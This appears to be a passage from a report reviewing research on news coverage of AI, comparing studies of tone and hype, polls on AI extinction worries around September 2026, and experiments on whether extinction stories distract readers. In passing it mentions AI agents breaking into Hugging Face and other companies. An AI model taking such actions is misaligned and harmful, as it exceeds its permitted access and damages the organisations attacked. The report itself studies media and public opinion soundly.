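This adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks. A story that warns readers about AI is likely to be rated negative because of the warning, so holding tone constant removes some of the caution the study was meant to measure. The drop from 15.1 to 5.0 shows that caution and negative tone go together, but not that a general habit of negative reporting produced the caution. Piper and Pearman say their data can't establish causes.

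The case for a general habit therefore depends mostly on the comparison articles, but the tone question may not have suited them. Both versions of the question in the paper's appendix ask how the story portrays AI, not how negative the story is overall. If the models answered the same question about the comparison articles, the 40.8% describes how AI came across in stories about something else, and would be a poor measure of whether North American news is negative in general.

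The term "negativity bias" also treats coverage in the other regions as the norm. *China Daily* is state-run, and the *South China Morning Post* belongs to Alibaba, which builds frontier models. North American newspapers may be too negative, or newspapers that can't freely criticise their government's plans or their owner's products may be too positive, and the numbers fit either explanation.

The choice of model to code the articles mattered about as much as the region. The appendix gives the log-odds of a cautionary keyword as 0.632, a probability of 65%, for a North American article that Gemini coded with the first version of the prompt. For GPT-4o the log-odds are 0.727 lower, a probability of 48%. Both models coded every article, so this difference doesn't favour any region, and the regional gap appeared with each model separately. But neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share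 of North American AI stories that are cautionary.

In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) looked for wording that attributes a human-like mind to AI systems in 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. The wording appeared but didn't dominate, and it varied more between outlets than between regions, which is another reason not to treat a region as a unit.

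### Why some studies find hype and others caution

| Study | Articles | Dates | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zai and colleagues | 1,588 from eight newspapers in four countries | Nov 2020 to Nov 2022 | People, compared with software | Progress frame leads; people found it mostly favourable, software mostly unfavourable |
| *Disappointment or hype?* | 208 from three US dailies | July 2021 to June 2022 | People | Benefits lead in 46%, costs in 37%; little grandiose language |
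| University of Manchester | Three newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil | June 2020 to Sept 2023 | Analysis of recurring ideas | AI as inevitable, its course uncertain |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 reporting harm | Jan 2022 to Oct 2024 | GPT-4o, checked by people | Societal harms 50.6%, existential 7.2% |
| Allaham and colleagues, US outlets | 7,893 reporting harm | Jan 2022 to Oct 2024 | GPT-4o, checked by people | Left and right stress different harms |
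| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 about AI, 4,000 for comparison | Jan 2022 to Sept 2024 | GPT-4o and Gemini | North America most cautionary, and more negative in general |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | 18,032 from 15 outlets | 2022 to 2024 | Software and people | Human-like wording present but not dominant |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | 498 on AI in Danish companies | 2025 | People, headlines and subheadings only | 47% positive, 21% negative |

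The claim that journalists hype AI has respectable support. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Much of that research describes the 2010s, when AI news often meant a new gadget, as in the 2018 British figures. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times and found hope for benefits such as better healthcare but also, even then, rising concern about losing control of AI.

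Results can depend on which outlets a study samples, even within a single country. In the Danish study, 54% of articles in trade publications were positive and 11% negative, compared with 38% and 34% in the national news media. A researcher who read only the trade press would call Danish coverage promotional, even though coverage in the national news media looks balanced.

Researchers also count different things. An article that raises concerns may have a positive headline, and one article may contain several people's opinions, which Zai and colleagues coded separately. Allaham and colleagues first removed every article that didn't mention a harm, so their percentages can't show whether coverage as a whole was positive or negative.

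Differing definitions of hype cause the most confusion. Vicsek and her colleagues found a little hype if the word means positive coverage, and almost none if it means grandiose promises. They also discuss "doomsday hype", a term for very high expectations of AI's abilities combined with a focus on catastrophe. By that definition, an article about superintelligence killing everyone is both hyped and alarmist, so the question of which word describes the press has no answer. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* broadens the idea further and treats hype as something that organises attention and resources in and around journalism, which it can do whether or not the promises come true.

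None of these studies checked whether the articles were accurate. If hype means claims that go beyond the evidence, counting excited or gloomy articles isn't enough to measure it. Someone also has to check their claims against the evidence. A headline in November 2026 announcing that AI had helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics would have sounded grandiose to anyone coding tone, even though it was true, while a calm article repeating the false claim that language models only retrieve old proofs would have seemed balanced. Checking accuracy takes much longer than coding tone and requires people who understand the subject, which is probably why researchers so rarely do it on a large scale.

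### Old articles in new papers

*Disappointment or hype?* came out in January 2026, but the newest article in its sample was published five months before ChatGPT was released. The newest article in Piper and Pearman's sample was more than two years old when their paper appeared. A reporter who writes "a 2026 study finds that AI coverage is cautious" will mislead readers unless the sentence also gives the dates of the articles studied.

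None of the samples in the table includes coverage of the July 2026 break-ins, the mathematical results of that autumn or Coxon's resignation. Bode may be right that coverage of extinction crowded out other AI news in September 2026. The 7.2% figure is not evidence against him, because it covers 2022 to 2024.

Piper and Pearman suggest that the regional pattern they found may last, because newspapers' habits of tone change slowly. That is plausible for tone but less so for subject matter, which changes with events such as an attack by AI agents. Piper and Pearman have published their prompts and dataset, so anyone with access to a news archive could run the same analysis on articles from 2026.

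The newest full sample is the Danish one, which ends in December 2025. It covers one small country and only articles about companies, so it is probably more positive than AI news as a whole.

More recent data come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, which runs a database of AI incidents and hazards reported in the news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media. Some themes grew as a share of the coverage, some shrank, and others fluctuated.

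By early December 2026 the database held about 19,500 incidents and hazards. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true because the total amount of AI news has grown so fast. The database also includes feared harm as well as harm that has happened, so a rising total wouldn't necessarily mean that AI systems were doing more damage. One entry from 1 December, for example, is a forecast headed "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI".

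## What the coverage does to its readers

Counting articles shows what news outlets publish, but not how it affects readers. Coverage of AI could change what readers know, what they worry about, and what they support or do, and one of these can change without the others. For example, someone who read about Jacob Coxon's resignation may have become more afraid without learning why he left or doing anything in response.

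### Knowledge, worry and action

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of that group named AI as one of their two most important issues. "Don't care" is too strong, because a voter can care about AI and still care more about rent and health care. But for most of those who expected extinction, the belief evidently didn't affect their politics.

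American adults have become more worried about AI without feeling better informed about it. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 45% said in March 2026, after another year of heavy coverage, that they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount" about AI, compared with 47% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. People were rating their own knowledge, though, and someone who learns more about AI may also discover how little they knew before.

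*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found a similar separation between knowledge and support in survey answers about the European Union's AI rules. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of the rules. Support for legal requirements was more closely related to trust, perceived risk and whether people thought the existing rules went far enough. These are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if newspapers explained the rules better.

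In October 2026, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons used AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust.

### Polls taken after the September warnings

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, and within about a week news outlets were reporting polls about human extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll with similar findings. The "Now" in that headline implies that most Americans weren't terrified before, which a single poll can't show. "Terrified" is doubtful too, since people can believe that AI could destroy humanity without being terrified.

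An earlier poll would help, but it wouldn't show that the coverage caused a change. Between spring and late September, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, three more companies disclosed break-ins, and senators began talking about extinction. Those events might have frightened people no matter how reporters described them. Comparing readers of the stories with non-readers wouldn't show that the coverage caused a change either, because people who already worry about AI are probably more likely to read about it.

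Small differences in wording can also produce very different numbers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In Jain's poll four months earlier, 27% called extinction likely. A person can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, such as a house fire, so a reporter who compared these figures could wrongly report that fear had nearly tripled.

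Comparisons of opinion over time are most reliable when surveys repeat the same question. Our World in Data notes that such long-run data on AI are rare because most surveys capture only one point in time. Two pollsters have asked Americans comparable questions both before and during September 2026.

| Question and group | Earlier results | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, all adults: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
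| YouGov, liberals: concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| YouGov, conservatives: concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% |

Quinnipiac's figures are the best evidence on what happened between spring and autumn, and they hardly changed. The large rise came before March, so neither the break-ins nor Coxon can explain it. But Quinnipiac's question is about daily life, and people could have become much more worried about extinction in September without changing their minds about whether AI would help or harm them at work.

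In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question that November, six months after the extinction statement made front pages, the figure was 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that it was 36% by the end of 2024. Worry was therefore no higher in November 2023 than before the year's biggest extinction story, though the story may have had an effect that faded by then or may have slowed a decline.

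The September comparison comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals and conservatives started out about equally worried, and only liberals became more worried. Both groups lived through the same events, but they follow different outlets and trust different politicians. The poll can't separate those influences or show when in the three years the change happened. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from 18 to 21 September that found a similar division, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious".

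Some worries about AI were rising before the summer's break-ins, as Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) found in a survey from late June. Other worries hardly changed through years of heavy coverage. In both July 2023 and 2025, YouGov found that 35% of American workers feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

The September polls mostly agree on what people want done. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose slowing down and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. These answers show support for a policy, but not how many people would vote for it or write to a senator.

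Researchers may soon be able to better measure how public opinion changed in the autumn. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked more than 1,300 American adults the same core questions about AI in February and March, and again in June and July. A third round would show whether opinion changed after the summer, though it still couldn't separate the effect of the news itself from the effect of how reporters covered it.

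### The claim that extinction stories distract people

Critics often complain that extinction stories draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. The journal Nature made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes as urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The most forceful recent version is Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), which The Intercept published six days after Coxon resigned. By then Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard argues that it doesn't matter whether they mean it. People across American politics had begun to oppose data centres, and campaigners were winning bans on AI in classrooms. Just then, the executives offered the public a different problem, an enormous future one that their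 own companies would be central to solving. Lennard calls this "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". The money for AI safety would also probably go to the people who were getting rich from AI.

Extinction could crowd out other subjects even if the public cared as much as ever about data centres, because a senator has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. But Lennard's evidence for this is mostly about timing. The executives spoke while opposition to data centres was growing, but also just after a string of break-ins and a resignation that put them under pressure to respond.

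### How Hoes and Gilardi tested it

The part of the claim about readers is easier to test. Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people and randomly assigns each to read either five headlines about extinction or none. The two groups will contain about the same mix of anxious people, Republicans and regular ChatGPT users. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the headlines caused the difference.

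Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments of this kind with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

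One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present dangers, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi based the headlines on real ones but had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

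Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For each outcome, they judged how capable AI was of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines, in points on the scale.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
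| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, on average three or four would still pass that test by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

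The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was modest. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-step scale, as if about one person in four had moved up one step.

Most ratings for immediate harm rose slightly among people who read extinction headlines, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines distracted people. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in May, when these readers thought immediate harms would matter less. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and it disappeared in June.

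June wasn't an exact repeat, though. The May sample was half British, and its participants rated only one statement of each kind, while the June participants rated all of them. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true June effect between −0.2 and +0.4, so a small loss of concern is still possible among Americans, but one as large as May's is unlikely.

The participants were also more concerned about immediate harms to begin with, and they rated existential risks well below immediate ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. Polls show the same order. In March 2026, YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 41% that a technology would end the human race. After three weeks of extinction news that September, Quinnipiac found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using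 AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves.

### What the experiments leave open

Some readers have taken Hoes and Gilardi's result further than it goes. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The title of Hoes and Gilardi's own paper is nearly as firm, but the text reports only that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes described the result best in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

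The experiments are good evidence against one version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people stop worrying about bias or job losses. They don't test Lennard's version, which is mainly about what powerful people do. Testing that would require studying lawmakers, for example by comparing the number of hearings on data centres before and after the September warnings.

Limited news space raises a similar problem. The control group read nothing, but in a newsroom an extinction story may replace one about a wrongful arrest. It would be more useful to compare people who read a normal mix of AI news with people who read a mix with more extinction stories.

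Reading five headlines in an experiment is also very different from living through three weeks of coverage on every channel. Small effects might add up, or people might get bored. By 2024 most participants had probably already heard the idea that AI could cause human extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of hearing it a little more.

Hoes and Gilardi also measured some behaviour, including whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on the ratings. It therefore provides much more evidence about how worried people are than about what they do.

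### Wording, messengers and calls to action

Critics of human-sounding language, such as "the model wanted" or "the AI thinks", worry that it misleads readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 Americans between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Some read about large language models and others about the recommendation systems that shops and streaming services use. Hou and colleagues made two versions of the excerpts for each subject, one with human-sounding language and one without. For example, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in the first version, and nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them" in the second.

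The two versions had almost the same effect. Hou and colleagues looked at thirteen outcomes, including who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control, and whether AI is good for society. With both subjects combined, the evidence favoured little or no difference on twelve outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence was weaker, and it was inconclusive on loss of control. An earlier experiment found that wording changed how people divided responsibility for AI-made art, so the question is still open, but a reporter's choice of a single verb probably doesn't change many readers' minds.

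Hou and colleagues also tested comprehension and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. Of the 200 people who read the plain version of the article about language models, 38 failed, compared with 25 of the 200 who read the human-sounding version. This difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, plain wording makes an article slightly harder to follow, a drawback that critics of human-sounding language rarely mention.

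A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about AI catastrophe. Afterwards they were much more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not. They also had less confidence in safety testing. The results on loss of control were inconclusive, even though loss of control is central to the argument about catastrophe.

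These results come from comparing the same people before and after reading, which is weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups. The questions about testing were also different the second time, which may explain some of the fall. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more convincing. Readers seem to respond more to an article's subject than to whether it describes software in human terms.

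Campaigners care more about action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Jain's voters fit this account well, since they expected extinction but ranked other issues higher. But the paper came out ten months before Coxon's thread, which had senators talking about extinction within two days. It is too early to know whether that pressure will last.

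A message can move people to act without informing them. A campaigner can reasonably choose the harm that gets the most signatures, but a reporter has to explain the risk the source is talking about.

Researchers have tested comparisons too, but mostly for other purposes. *Method, Mind, and Morality* mentions experiments that introduced a chatbot as a book, a dog, a toddler or a trained professional to see how warm and competent it seemed. The results are useful to designers, but they don't show whether "grown, not built" helps anyone understand alignment. In the survey on extinction risk, people put the probability at 5% or at one in 15 million, depending on the answer format. This shows that the format strongly affects the probabilities people give, but not how readers understand a probability they are given.

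The same warning might also work differently coming from Amodei than from Geoffrey Hinton, since only 24% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Hou and colleagues tested this by varying the speaker.

Experiments make up a small part of the research on public attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% used ordinary surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments. Artificial general intelligence, the kind of system most extinction arguments are about, was almost absent from the studies.

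### The ideas readers already have

Readers fit a new story into what they already believe about AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* draws on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024, and on 57 interviews, to describe three disagreements that organise those beliefs. The first is whether AI is made by experts writing rules or by training with huge amounts of data and computing power. The second is whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a mind. The third is whether people should speed up or slow down AI development.

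These beliefs could change how a reader interprets the Hugging Face story. Someone who thinks programmers write an AI system's behaviour line by line will probably assume that someone at OpenAI told the agents to attack. A reader who thinks of AI as a mind may see a rebellion, while one who thinks of it as a tool may suspect that the story is an excuse for careless engineering. A sentence explaining how training works would help all three readers.

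The interviews, conducted in 2021 and 2023, were all with AI professionals, so they are indirect evidence about the public. Even the professionals struggled to keep up with new information, talk about AI with family and colleagues, decide who was responsible for its effects, and weigh one goal against another. Readers with less time and training probably find these tasks harder. According to the study, nuanced positions are also hard to promote because people fall back on the frames they know.

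Many people hold hopeful and fearful ideas about AI at once. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked Americans about the use of AI in science and technology. In the survey, 69.5% said it would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 59.4% said it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. But 65.9% agreed that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and more people expected it to make the average person's life better (45.4%) than worse (34.9%). Many of the same people must have agreed with both the hopeful and the fearful statements, so a story about a cure and a story about a break-in can each confirm something the same reader already believed.

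Reporters can't easily guess which ideas a given reader holds. In a study by Clearer Thinking, demographic traits explained only 8% of the differences in how much people worried about AI. Political views had no significant effect on overall concern, which matches YouGov's figures from 2023 but not its figures from September 2026.
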